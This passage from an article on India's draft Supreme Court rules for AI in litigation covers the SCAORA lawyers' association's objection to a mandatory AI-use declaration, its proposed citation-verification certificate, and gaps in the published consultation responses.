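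Lawyers are less supportive of restrictions on their own use of AI. Regulation 43 would make them declare any use of AI in preparing a document for court. SCAORA wants the Supreme Court to drop this requirement, arguing that advocates are already responsible for everything they file and that a declaration could prejudice the judge against their client. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* adds that the draft leaves unclear whether lawyers would have to declare translation software or a word processor's grammar suggestions.

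SCAORA would instead have advocates certify that they have personally verified every citation. This would address invented precedents more directly than a declaration, since it would apply wherever the citation came from. But SCAORA proposes the certificate only for petitions asking the Supreme Court to hear an appeal, so it wouldn't help a trial judge in Surat who copies a false case from a lawyer's brief.

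These responses come from groups with a professional interest in courts and digital rights. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have published all the responses, so software companies or overworked trial judges may have asked for the opposite. Justice Narasimha assured SCAORA that the committee would consider the association's recommendations extensively. If the committee drops the presumption in regulation 16, opponents of Gujarat's ban will lose their best textual argument.
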